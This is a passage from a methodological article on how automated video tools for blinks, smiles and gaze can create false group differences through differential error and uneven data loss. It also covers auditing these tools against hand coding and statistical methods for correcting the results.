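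Measurement error is differential when *a*, *b* or the amount of noise depends on the group. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, use the same equation for what people report eating. That error is differential if, for example, ill people remember their diets differently from healthy people. Epidemiologists often measure a possible cause with error and relate it to an illness, while behavioural researchers more often measure the outcome with error and compare it between groups. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) covers both cases.

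Errors can differ between groups even when a tool works equally well for both under the same conditions. For example, if researchers film patients in a clinic and a comparison group at home, differences in lighting and cameras may make the tool less accurate for one group.

### A different *a*: the false group difference

Take two groups of 50 people who really blink equally often, 15 times a minute on average. In the second group the tool adds six false blinks a minute, as a fixed threshold can do for people with narrow eye openings. With *b* at 1 in both groups, the true rates cancel and only the difference in *a* remains:

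(6 + 15) − (0 + 15) = 6

If blink rates have a standard deviation of 8 within each group, the false difference of 6 is 0.75 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a fairly large effect. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 8 × √(2/50), or 1.6, so the *t* value will be around 3.75, above the 1.98 needed for significance. About 96 per cent of such studies would report a difference that doesn't exist.

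| People per group | Chance of a significant result | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 0.9 to 11.1 blinks |
| 50 | 96% | 2.8 to 9.2 blinks |
| 200 | practically 100% | 4.4 to 7.6 blinks |

The true difference is zero, so a larger sample only makes researchers more certain of the wrong answer. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes systematic error as error that would remain even in an infinitely large study.

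Large samples can also make tiny biases statistically significant. If a study with some 740,000 participants, like the one on smiling in 12 countries, compared two equal halves of its sample, a bias that shifted one half's scores by one hundredth of a standard deviation would produce a significant difference 99 per cent of the time. Large samples are one of the main attractions of automatic coding, so its users have more reason than most researchers to check an effect's size before its *p*-value.

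The same shift can hide a real difference. If the second group really blinked six fewer times a minute than the first, the tool would report identical rates.

In practice, *a* will rarely be the same for everyone in a group. Suppose a quarter of the second group each get 24 false blinks a minute and the rest get none. The group's average still rises by six, but its median rises by only about 3.4 and its standard deviation grows from 8 to 13. A plot of individual scores would show a cluster of people with implausibly high rates, which the two averages don't show.

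### A different *b*: the false interaction

Many researchers avoid comparing groups directly. They measure each person twice, for example before and during a funny film, and ask whether the change is larger in one group. Statisticians call such a difference in change an interaction. Subtracting the first score from the second removes *a*, whatever its size:

(*a* + *b* × second true score) − (*a* + *b* × first true score) = *b* × true change

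But *b* is still there. To see where it comes from, let *p* be the share of frames in which a person really smiles. The tool marks a smile in the real smiles it catches and in the other frames where it gives a false alarm, so

observed share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives the form of the error model, with *a* = 1 − specificity and *b* = sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the next example, people in both groups smile 30 per cent of the time before the film and 50 per cent of the time during it.

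| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| *a* | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| *b* | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Observed smiling before the film | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| Observed smiling during the film | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| Observed rise | 17 points | 11 points |

The true rise is 20 points in both groups, but the researcher would conclude that the film amused the second group less. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, a study with 50 people per group would find this false difference between the groups statistically significant about 70 per cent of the time.

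Similar baselines don't show that a tool is equally accurate for two groups. Here the starting rates differ by only one point because the second group's extra false alarms almost exactly offset the smiles that the tool misses. If both groups had truly smiled for a third of the time, the tool would have reported the same rate for each. If they had smiled for only 10 per cent of the time before the film, it would have reported 13.5 and 20.5 per cent, a gap that researchers might have questioned.

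Expressing the rise as a percentage of the baseline doesn't help either, because dividing by the baseline cancels *b* only if *a* is zero. The true increase is 67 per cent, but the observed increases are 56 and 35 per cent.

Subtraction also fails if *a* changes between the two measurements. Looking down can produce false blinks in people with narrow eye openings, so a study that compares listening with reading could find that only one group blinks more while reading, even if nobody's blink rate changed.

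A low *b* can also make a relationship look weaker in one group. Suppose that true smiling and sociability correlate at 0.5 in both groups of the example, and that the standard deviation is 1 for true smiling and 0.75 for the noise. The observed correlation would be 0.37 in the first group and 0.30 in the second, because the second group has a weaker signal but the same amount of noise.

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, found that models predicting interview ratings from video performed differently for men and women. They recorded mock job interviews with 733 people, mostly students, and had trained raters judge how hireable each person was. They then selected 262 men and 262 women with nearly equal average ratings and trained models to predict the ratings. For models that used only facial expressions and body motion, the correlation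 with the human ratings averaged just 0.16 overall and was 0.15 higher for women than for men. When the models picked the top 10 per cent, they chose one sex at about half the rate of the other, whereas the raters' own scores would have selected equal shares.

Booth and colleagues also standardised every feature separately for men and women, but the gap stayed at 0.16. Standardising removes any difference in average and spread between the two groups, but it can't add information missing from the scores.

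The gap appeared in all 100 runs of the analysis, but every run used the same 524 people. With 262 of each sex, the margin of error on the difference between two correlations is about 0.17, so the true gap could be close to zero. The study also cannot show that the face software misread men, since the raters may have given more weight to women's expressions.

### Equal random noise

Noise of the same size in both groups makes a real difference harder to find, but on average it doesn't create a false one. If one group blinks four more times a minute than the other and the standard deviation is 8, the effect is half a standard deviation, and a study with 50 people per group will detect it 70 per cent of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 6 raises the total to √(8² + 6²), or 10, which reduces the effect to 0.4 standard deviations and the chance of detecting it to 51 per cent. Unlike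 the false difference, this problem can be fixed with a larger sample, and 78 people per group would bring the chance back to 70 per cent.

Random noise does more damage when the noisy score is the predictor. If a researcher uses blink rate to predict tiredness, the slope is multiplied by the share of the observed variance that is real, here 64/100. Keogh and White call this the regression dilution ratio. If the noise in a second group had a standard deviation of 8, the ratio there would be 64/128, and blink rate would seem to be a weaker predictor of tiredness in that group. Random noise alone can therefore create a false interaction if its size differs between groups.

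Keogh and White point out that when a model contains several noisy predictors, the error in any one result can go in either direction, even if the noise is equal across groups. A researcher who compares smiling between groups and adjusts for head movement runs this risk. If the tool measures head movement poorly, the adjustment removes only part of its influence, and the rest can look like a group difference in smiling.

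Random jitter in the picture can also become a systematic error in the score, as it did with Fay's false blinks and the path recorded for Joel's motionless wrist. Jitter can only increase a blink count or a path length, so the error doesn't average out over a longer recording.

### Measurement invariance

In the error model, measurement invariance means that *a*, *b* and the noise are the same in every group. Psychologists who study questionnaires distinguish several levels of invariance. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* uses a scheme in which metric invariance requires equal loadings, which correspond to *b*, and scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which correspond to *a*. A stricter level adds equal noise. The level a study needs depends on what it compares.

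| What the study compares | What must be equal between groups |
|---|---|
| Average scores | *a* and *b* |
| Changes within people | *b*, with an *a* that stays constant across conditions |
| Correlations between scores | *b* and the noise |

*Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) treats invariance as a condition for any meaningful comparison of group averages on surveys of values and attitudes. Researchers can test for it because a questionnaire has many items. If people from one country agree with one item more than their other answers would predict, that item probably means something different there.

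This test works less well for video software. A blink rate is a single number, so there are no other items to compare it with. OpenFace returns many action units, but one misplaced landmark can push several of them in the same direction. That looks just like a real difference in expression, so researchers still need hand coding.

A tool that is equally accurate for two groups can also produce a false difference between them. Li, Yeh and Huang nevertheless relied on accuracy when they reported that two expression programs violated invariance. Suppose people in both groups smile half the time. The tool has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 in the first group, and a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 in the second. It is right in 85 per cent of frames for both, but it detects smiling in 55 per cent of frames for the first group and 45 per cent for the second.

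### When a tool drops participants

Tools also fail to return usable data for some people, and researchers then exclude them. If those people behave differently from the rest, excluding them changes the result even when every remaining score is accurate.

Attention studies are especially exposed, because inattentive participants turn away and move about, which makes their faces and eyes harder to track. Suppose two groups are equally attentive and attention follows a normal distribution. In the first group the software loses the least attentive 5 per cent, and in the second the least attentive 25 per cent. When the bottom share *q* of a normal distribution disappears, the average of the rest rises by

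height of the normal curve at the cut-off / (1 − *q*)

standard deviations. That is 0.103/0.95, or 0.11, for the first group and 0.318/0.75, or 0.42, for the second. The group that the tool handles worse now looks 0.3 standard deviations more attentive. Starting from 100 people per group, about 70 per cent of studies would find this difference significant.

This is close to a worst case, since tools don't remove people strictly in order of attention. If the software excludes people based on a measure of data quality that correlates 0.3 with attention, the false difference falls to about 0.09 standard deviations. If the losses are unrelated to attention, the study loses only statistical power.

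Studies do lose data this unevenly. *Clinical Utility of Eye Tracking in Assessing Distractibility in Children* required at least half of the gaze samples and some evidence that a child had understood the task. These rules excluded 43 per cent of one clinical group, 16 per cent of another and 7 per cent of typically developing children. The excluded children were younger and had lower IQs than the rest. If those excluded from the first group had also been its most distractible children, the exclusions would have lowered the group's average distractibility by more than half a standard deviation. *Obstacle Avoidance, Visual Detection Performance, and Eye-Scanning Behavior of Glaucoma Patients*, a smaller driving study, excluded the eye data of seven patients and one control participant.

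How researchers apply an exclusion rule affects which participants they keep. *Deep learning and eye tracking* describes a common rule that drops anyone whose share of missing samples is more than two standard deviations above the average. For example, one group might lose 5 per cent of its samples on average, with a standard deviation of 3, while an equally large group loses 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10. If researchers apply the rule to everyone together, the limit is about 34 per cent, which removes roughly 9 per cent of the second group and nobody from the first. If they apply it to each group separately, they would drop people in the first group who lost 12 per cent and keep people in the second who lost 35 per cent.

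People can also drop out of a comparison because their group is unknown. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested software that guesses people's race from their names, using voters who had reported their own race. One language model left 75 per cent of Black voters without a label, but only 18 per cent of Hispanic voters. Another tool, which used only surnames, labelled 82 per cent of Black voters as White. Wrong labels make real differences between groups look smaller. If a fifth of each of two equal groups carries the other group's label, a true difference of four blinks a minute is measured as 2.4. The study covers names, not video, but software that guesses a participant's race or sex from the face can cause the same problems.

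### Three studies that lost data

Chen-Sankey, Elhabashy and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Visual Attention to Tobacco Marketing Materials Among Young Adult Smokers*, give an unusually full account of who drops out of a webcam study. They invited 2,023 American smokers aged 18 to 34 to look at an e-cigarette advertisement while a commercial program tracked their gaze. 1,887 started the task, 777 finished it, and 381, fewer than one in five of those invited, produced data that the program accepted as accurate enough.

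Black participants were less likely than White participants to finish (odds ratio 0.64, adjusted for other characteristics; 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.91). If 38 per cent of White participants finished, about 28 per cent of comparable Black participants would. Among those who finished, race was not linked to whether the data were usable.

This result doesn't point to a tool that fails on dark skin. People may not have finished because they had no camera, had a slow connection or didn't want to be filmed, and Chen-Sankey and colleagues could only guess at the reasons. The result also isn't strong evidence that the tool works equally well for everyone. Only 208 of the original participants were Black, and most participants never finished, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in usability.

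The odds of getting usable data were 1.5 times as high for women as for men, five times as high on phones and tablets as on computers, and twice as high for current e-cigarette users as for others. Chen-Sankey and colleagues suggest that e-cigarette users found the advertisements more interesting and so paid more attention.

That explanation would be a problem for the study, which was meant to measure attention and compare users with nonusers. Suppose the program kept only people above the same level of attention in both groups, and this included half of the users and, at those odds, 32 per cent of the nonusers. Users overall would then be 0.45 standard deviations more attentive than nonusers, but the difference among the people left in the data would be only 0.14. Chen-Sankey and colleagues propose recruiting extra people from groups that often drop out. This would balance the numbers, but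 the extra recruits who stayed would be just as unrepresentative of their groups as those who stayed before.

The second case is *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* (2019), from a laboratory in Bangalore. Banerjee, Grover and colleagues asked 37 people to keep their eyes on a central cross while watching for changes elsewhere on the screen, and monitored their gaze with an infrared tracker. They removed trials in which the gaze strayed by more than 2°, the person blinked or the tracker lost the pupil for over a tenth of a second. They then excluded the seven people who had lost more than 30 per cent of their trials.

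All the participants were South Asian, and Banerjee and colleagues write that several had irises so dark that the tracker had trouble distinguishing them from the pupil. This is surprising, because infrared trackers usually work better with brown irises than with blue ones. The paper reports no contrast measurements, so the explanation is uncertain. It also doesn't report how many of the seven participants lost trials because of the tracker and how many because they looked away. Without another ethnic group for comparison, nobody can tell whether a 19 per cent loss is unusually high.

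Banerjee and colleagues checked whether removing trials had changed the pattern of responses among the 30 people they kept, and found that it had not. This check is useful and few studies report one, but it can't show how including the seven excluded people would have affected the results. Some of them may have been poor at holding their gaze, which could matter in a study of attention.

Blink research supplies the third case. Demiral, Manza and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal D1 and D2 receptor availability are selectively associated with eye-blink rates*, wanted to know whether blinking reflects the brain's dopamine system. They measured dopamine receptors in 32 people with a brain scanner, and counted blinks with an infrared tracker on one day after a stimulant drug and on another after a placebo. They dropped sessions in which the pupil had too little contrast, the signal kept failing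 or the eyes seemed closed for more than 40 per cent of the time. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| | Took part | Sessions kept after the drug | Sessions kept after the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| African American | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Everyone | 32 | 25 | 17 |

On placebo days the study kept 71 per cent of Caucasian participants and 33 per cent of African American participants. With so few people, gaps this large could arise by chance (an exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 for the placebo days and 0.08 for the drug days). The paper doesn't break down the reasons for exclusion by race, so weak pupil contrast may have had little to do with the gaps.

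Demiral and colleagues never compared racial groups, so the losses couldn't produce a false racial difference. But the losses may have affected the main result, which was that blink rates correlated with some receptor measures after the drug but not after the placebo. A correlation of 0.40 is significant with 25 people, but with 17 it has to reach 0.48, so uneven losses made it harder to find a relationship on placebo days. They don't explain the whole pattern, because the two conditions also differed significantly in one brain region.

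The missing placebo sessions probably included the sleepiest participants, since long eye closure was a reason for exclusion. In the 16 people with data from both days, eyes were closed 21 per cent of the time after the placebo and 4 per cent after the drug. The drug's real effect on eye closure may have been larger than this difference.

*Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, a guide to measuring pupil size, advises researchers to set exclusion rules in advance and to report how many people they excluded and why. Readers of these three studies would also have needed those reasons reported separately for each group.

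### Findings that researchers have challenged

A short search of the literature found no behavioural finding that researchers had revised or withdrawn because a tool made more errors for one group than for another. The search may have missed cases described in other terms.

The closest example of a tool error changing a research finding is a dispute over old portraits. In 2020 Safra and colleagues reported that faces in European paintings had come to look more trustworthy between 1500 and 2000, and linked this to a rise in social trust. Their program detected action units in each portrait and used them to rate its trustworthiness. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, objected that the program was trained on all-white, computer-generated faces and on the judgements of mostly Western participants. The program's ratings of real faces correlated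 with human ratings at only 0.22, so the two shared about 5 per cent of their variation.

Spanton and Guest did not rerun the analysis with a different tool or measure the program's errors for any group. Most of the people in the portraits were also white, so the all-white training faces are unlikely to explain a trend across the portraits. Their stronger objections to the original claim are that the portraits mainly showed rich men and that looking trustworthy is different from trusting other people.

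Disagreements between eye-movement studies have so far had explanations other than demographic bias in the tracking tools. In *Differences in Looking at Own- and Other-Race Faces Are Subtle and Analysis-Dependent*, Arizpe, Kravitz and colleagues (2016) examined why studies disagree about whether people look differently at faces of their own and other races, and concluded that the differences are small and depend on how researchers analyse the data. The reversed difference between autistic and typically developing children that Hessels and Hooge describe came from a program's settings.

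The lack of revised findings is weak evidence that the existing findings are sound. To show that a tool created a group difference, someone has to hand-code part of the original recordings for each group, and often nobody can. For example, Chen-Sankey and colleagues promised participants that the research team would never see the videos, and the software gave the team only summary measures of gaze.

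## Checking a tool and correcting the results

Researchers can do this hand coding before they publish, while they still have the videos. Published benchmarks can't replace it, because a tool's errors depend on the camera, the lighting and the participants as well as the software. The same check is needed after any change to the tool, such as setting a blink threshold for each participant, rebalancing the training data or using a separate face model for each group. A tool that performed well on virtual agents also needs this check.

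### Choosing what to code

The check compares the tool's output with hand coding, separately for each group:

1. The researcher picks participants at random within each group, then picks short stretches of each person's video at random, from every condition of the study.
2. Coders label these stretches without seeing the tool's output and, if possible, without knowing the condition or the hypothesis.
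3. Two or more coders label some of the same stretches, which shows how far they agree for each group.
4. The researcher counts the events that the tool caught and missed and the non-events that it marked by mistake, and calculates sensitivity and specificity for each group.

Coders who can see the tool's label are likely to agree with it in doubtful cases, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is. The sample of video they code should also include stretches in which the software found no face, since otherwise the check covers only the easier parts.

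Coders and software also need the same definition of the event. In *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* (Nikolov, Yurkovic‐Harding and colleagues, 2026), coders marked a face whenever any part of one was visible, even a single eye. Many face detectors need to see more of the face, so some of the "misses" came from the difference in definitions. If one group sat closer to the camera and more often appeared with half a face in view, this difference would look like demographic bias.

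Random sampling is slow when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one group's recordings hold 10,000 frames, the eyes are closed in 500 of them, and the tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, as it did for Ben in the first example. It marks 1,400 frames as closed, 450 of them correctly, and misses 50 closed-eye frames among the other 8,600. To save time, coders could label all 1,400 marked frames and a random tenth of the rest. They would find 450 closed-eye frames among the marked frames and about 5 in the random sample.

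Each of the five missed closures stands for ten, so the estimated sensitivity is 450/(450 + 50), or 90 per cent. Dividing 450 by 455 instead would give 99 per cent, which is far too high. This method saves a lot of coding, but the estimate depends heavily on a few frames. If the coders had found three missed closures instead of five, the estimate would be 94 per cent, and with eight it would be 85 per cent.

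For blink counts, researchers can report false blinks per minute instead of specificity, because the non-blinks in a minute can't be counted.

### How many people and events

To estimate a sensitivity of about 90 per cent to within 5 points either way, with 95 per cent confidence, a researcher needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138

real events in each group. This assumes that the events are independent, which events from the same person usually aren't. If ten events come from each person and the tool's successes on them correlate at 0.3, the number has to be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The researcher then needs about 510 events from 51 people.

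| Events coded per person | People needed per group | Events needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 |
| 2 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 61 | 305 |
| 10 | 51 | 510 |
| 50 | 43 | 2,170 |

Coding more of each person's video soon stops helping. At this correlation, a margin of 5 points requires at least about 42 people, however much video is coded from each. An audit should therefore code a short stretch of video from each of many people.

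Comparing two groups takes more data than describing one. If each group's sensitivity has a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 per cent sensitivity in one group and 80 per cent in the other, a researcher needs 196 independent events per group, or about 73 people per group with ten events each.

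Many studies have fewer participants than that. With 30 people per group, the best plan is to code some video from everyone. Ten events per person would give a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points for each group's sensitivity, which is small enough to reveal a serious failure.

For rare behaviours, most of the effort in checking a tool should go into its specificity. If two groups have the same true rate *p*, a gap in sensitivity shifts the difference between their observed rates by the gap times *p*, while a gap in specificity shifts it by the gap times (1 − *p*). When eyes are closed 5 per cent of the time, a 5-point gap in sensitivity creates a false difference of 0.25 points, compared with 4.75 points for the same gap in specificity.

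Estimating a specificity of 98 per cent to within one point takes about 750 open-eye frames per group, before allowing for correlation. Those frames are quick to code. In one dataset that Nikolov and colleagues used, four coders each judged whether 34,013 frames contained a face, which took about 80 hours altogether, or 1,700 frames an hour for each coder. Judging a slight smile would take longer.

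Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference between groups they can tolerate. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit, they have evidence that the tool performs similarly enough for both groups. A *p*-value above 0.05 isn't evidence of this, because a small sample can produce one even when the difference is large.

### Two small checks

Eschman, Todd and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Data Collection During a Pandemic*, used OpenFace to work out whether young children were looking at the left, centre or right of a display. They developed the method for testing children at home, but most of their recordings were of six-month-olds and three-year-olds filmed in the laboratory. Only 12 children, aged four to six, took part from home.

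OpenFace's confidence score averaged 77 per cent for 11 Black children and 87 per cent for 57 White children. Eschman and colleagues report no significant difference by race (*p* = 0.227). Their averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap from 27 points lower for Black children to 7 points higher, so the data are compatible with no gap or a very large one.

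If the true gap were 10 points, a study with groups of this size would have had about a 45 per cent chance of finding it with the standard *t*-test, which assumes that scores vary equally in both groups. The Black children's scores varied much more, and a test that allows for this would have had only about a 22 per cent chance. An 80 per cent chance would require about 64 children in each group.

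By contrast, agreement with the standard was higher for Black children (93 per cent) than for White children (85 per cent). Eschman and colleagues again report no significant difference (*p* = 0.189), but their tests seem to compare all the race categories at once, including one with two children. A direct comparison of the Black and White children, using the published figures and allowing for unequal spread, gives a *p*-value below 0.01. Taken alone, this result would suggest the method works better for Black children.

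Age could explain part of both results. The six-month-olds had lower confidence scores than the three-year-olds (84 against 96 per cent) but higher agreement (90 against 86 per cent). If a larger share of the Black children were six months old, age would tend to lower their confidence scores and raise their agreement, which matches the observed gaps. The paper doesn't break down race by age, so readers can't check this.

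The two measures also assess different programs. The confidence score comes from OpenFace, while the agreement figure is for a small neural network that classified OpenFace's output as left, centre or right. Eschman and colleagues trained this network on a random half of each child's frames and tested it on the other half, so it could learn to correct for consistent errors, such as OpenFace placing a child's gaze too low. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, which made the test easier than one on a new recording. The agreement figures therefore apply only to researchers who train the network on each child in the same way.

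To study how often infants have faces in view, Nikolov and colleagues ran 13 face detectors on video from head cameras worn by ten four-month-olds, ten eight-month-olds and ten toddlers. For the two younger groups, they also compared the detectors' F1 scores by race and found no significant difference for any detector (all *p* > 0.06).

The samples were far too small for this to be reassuring. There were three Black and four White infants at four months, and one Black and five White infants at eight months. Even if a detector had done worse for all three Black four-month-olds than for any of the White ones, a rank-based test would have given a *p*-value of 2/35, or 0.057, so it could not have reached significance however the detector performed. Nikolov and colleagues advise caution because of the small numbers.

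A second problem is that the camera on an infant's head films other people. The paper reports the infants' race, but the faces in the video belonged mostly to parents and sometimes to the two experimenters. The comparison still has some value because infants often share their parents' skin tone, but some of the infants were of mixed race and the paper doesn't report the experimenters' race. A proper test would label the people whose faces the software had to find.

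The study is much more useful for choosing a detector. In the eight-month-olds' videos, the median share of face frames detected ranged from 2 per cent for YuNet to 69 per cent for the largest version of YOLOv11Face. RetinaFace found only 46 per cent, but 99 per cent of the frames it marked contained a face, compared with 72 per cent for YOLOv11Face. Of these two, RetinaFace is the better choice when false detections matter more than missed faces.

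### Correcting a rate

Once researchers know a tool's sensitivity and specificity for a group, they can work back from the observed rate to the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It is the equation for the observed share of smiling frames, solved for *p*. It recovers the true figures in the film example, where the tool made one group seem less amused than the other.

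| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.85 |
| Observed before the film | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| Corrected | 0.255 / 0.85 = 30% | 0.165 / 0.55 = 30% |
| Observed during the film | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| Corrected | 0.425 / 0.85 = 50% | 0.275 / 0.55 = 50% |

For counts, the same step uses the error model directly and estimates the true count as (observed − *a*)/*b*. In the earlier blink example, where *a* was 3 and *b* was 0.8, an observed rate of 11 is corrected to (11 − 3)/0.8 = 10.

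The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the researcher estimated sensitivity from 138 independent events and specificity from 138 independent non-events. The corrected rate before the film then has a margin of error of 3.5 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second, even if the observed rates are exact. The difference between the groups has a margin of about 9 points, so although the correction removes the false difference, the study can no longer detect a small real one.

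The margin grows as the denominator shrinks. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when a tool is equally likely to report an event whether or not one happened, because the denominator is then zero. The formula can also return impossible values. In the second group, it would turn an observed rate of 12 per cent into −5 per cent, because the tool's false alarms should exceed 12 per cent even if nobody smiled. Impossible values are most likely with single participants, so the formula is safer for group averages.

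Changes within people are easier to correct than levels, because the false alarms cancel when one measurement is subtracted from another. In the second group, dividing the measured rise of 11 points by 0.55 gives a corrected rise of 20 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points from the audit.

The correction assumes that the error rates apply to the recordings being corrected. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the method needs unbiased accuracy estimates for the specific application. A sensitivity measured in the manufacturer's test or under another laboratory's lighting doesn't meet that condition. Neither does one measured on the "before" recordings if the film changes how people sit.

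The formula does work when the behaviour is more or less common in the hand-labelled sample than in the rest of the data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it on software that grades AI language models' answers, varying the share of good answers in the hand-labelled sample. The formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while another method trained on the same labels was off by up to 14. A researcher can therefore estimate sensitivity from a sample with extra smiles, provided those smiles are as easy to detect as the rest.

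### Correcting an average with a coded sample

The next two methods don't need sensitivity or specificity, so they also work for intensities, durations and other scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the tool's average for the people nobody coded and add the average difference between hand coding and tool in the people somebody did:

corrected average = tool's average + average of (hand − tool)

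Suppose a group has 240 people who blink 15 times a minute, and the tool adds an average of six false blinks. Coders count the blinks of 40 people chosen at random, and their counts average six lower than the tool's. The tool reports an average of 21 for the other 200, so the corrected average is 21 − 6, or 15.

The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (hand − tool) / coded people + variance of tool scores / other people)

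The method works well if the tool's error is similar for everyone, because 40 people are then enough to pin it down. If the error varies a lot, the corrected average can be less precise than simply using the 40 hand counts and ignoring the software. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight:

corrected average = hand average + weight × (tool's average for the others − tool's average for the coded people)

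A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the tool. The program picks the weight that gives the most precise result. The table compares the margins when true blink rates have a standard deviation of 8.

| Method | Error similar for everyone (standard deviation 4) | 24 false blinks for a quarter of people, none for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hand counts of 40 people only | ±2.5 | ±2.5 |
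| Original method | ±1.8 | ±3.7 |
| With the best weight | ±1.4 | ±2.1 |

The right-hand column is more likely to apply to a fixed blink threshold, because such a threshold fails badly for a few people. In that case the software adds little to the hand counts, and the researcher might do better to adjust the threshold first.

Researchers have to correct the results separately for each group. If the tool adds six blinks in one group and none in the other, the average correction across both is three. Subtracting three from everyone's count changes the group averages from 15 and 21 to 12 and 18, which leaves the false difference of six.

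The basic method assumes that the coded and uncoded people come from the same population, which random selection ensures. It also assumes that nobody used the hand-coded data to develop the tool. A researcher who adjusts a smile cut-off until it matches the 40 hand-coded videos, and then uses those videos to measure the remaining error, will underestimate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the basic idea from survey sampling, and their examples include galaxies and proteins but no video of behaviour.

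### Correcting a regression

Many studies need more than an average because they relate behaviour to group, age and condition together. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning for these analyses in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. They wrote it for political scientists who use language models to label large numbers of documents, but researchers can also apply it to video clips.

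First, a model learns from the coded clips to predict the hand code from the tool's output and from other known facts, such as the participant's group. It never makes predictions for clips it learned from. Every clip then gets the value

prediction + (hand code − prediction) / chance of being coded

where the second part is zero for clips that nobody coded. Suppose the coders labelled a random tenth of the clips. The model predicts 0.6 for one of them, and the coder sees a smile, which counts as 1. Its value is 0.6 + 0.4/0.1, or 4.6. No clip can contain 4.6 smiles, but this one stands in for nine similar clips that kept their prediction of 0.6, and the average of all ten is 1. The researcher uses these values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

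The method is valid even if the tool's errors differ between groups or the prediction model is poor. It requires that the researcher knows each clip's chance of being coded and that every clip has some chance. The chances may be unequal, so a study can code more clips from a small group or more of the clips that the tool marked as smiles. Skipping every clip in which the tool lost the face would break the second requirement, because those clips would have no chance of being coded.

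Egami and colleagues show that even highly accurate labels can still need correction. In one simulation the labels were 90 per cent accurate, yet the 95 per cent confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. They also tried the method on 18 real collections of text. In a misinformation task where the software was right 78 per cent of the time, its uncorrected estimate of how common misinformation was had a typical error of 9.2 percentage points. Using 100 hand-labelled documents alone reduced the error to 5.0 points, and combining them with the software's labels reduced it to 4.3.

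The last step reduces error about as much as hand-coding 35 per cent more documents would. It reduced the error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points in a task on toxic language, where the software was right 57 per cent of the time. Most of the benefit in these tests came from having a random hand-coded sample at all, so a small laboratory that analyses only its hand-coded clips loses less than it might expect.

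Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, applied the method to photographs, including pictures of protests. In video, frames and clips from the same person are not independent. The simplest solution is to combine each person's data into one score per condition before the correction. Another is for the program to draw whole participants at random with replacement, repeat the entire correction on each of thousands of such draws, and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled scientific papers instead of people because it had many comparisons from each paper.

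### When the hand coders are biased

Every correction described so far relies on the hand codes being correct. Suppose two groups both smile 30 per cent of the time, but the coders miss a tenth of the smiles in one group. The corrected rates will be 27 and 30 per cent, however much video they code. Chen and Joo found evidence of this risk in emotion labels when they compared how annotators labelled the same facial movements in men and women.

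Coders can agree closely and still share a bias, and the usual way of settling disagreements doesn't detect it. For the infants' videos, Nikolov and colleagues had a third coder look only at the 3.9 per cent of frames on which the first two disagreed. If both had overlooked a dark-skinned face in a dark corner, the third coder would not have checked that frame.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a remedy for this. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert can review most of the cases on which the coders disagreed, but every case on which they agreed must also have some chance of review. The program then applies the correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then using the corrected labels to correct the software's output. In tests on simulated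 data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert's decisions alone.

The method still assumes the expert is right. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one their review procedure would assign, so a bias in the procedure would remain. Researchers can reduce that risk by asking coders about visible movements, such as a raised lip corner, and not naming emotions in the questions. They can also recruit coders from each of the groups in the study and compare their codes for the same clips.

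For some behaviours, researchers can check a tool without a coder. Participants can look at dots in known positions or blink when they hear a tone, so the researcher knows what they should have done. Eschman and colleagues did this with the children at home, using bright, animated shapes in known places on the screen. The approach works best for gaze. A smile on request is usually bigger than a spontaneous one, so a tool that detects it may still miss the smiles in the study.

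### Planning the study

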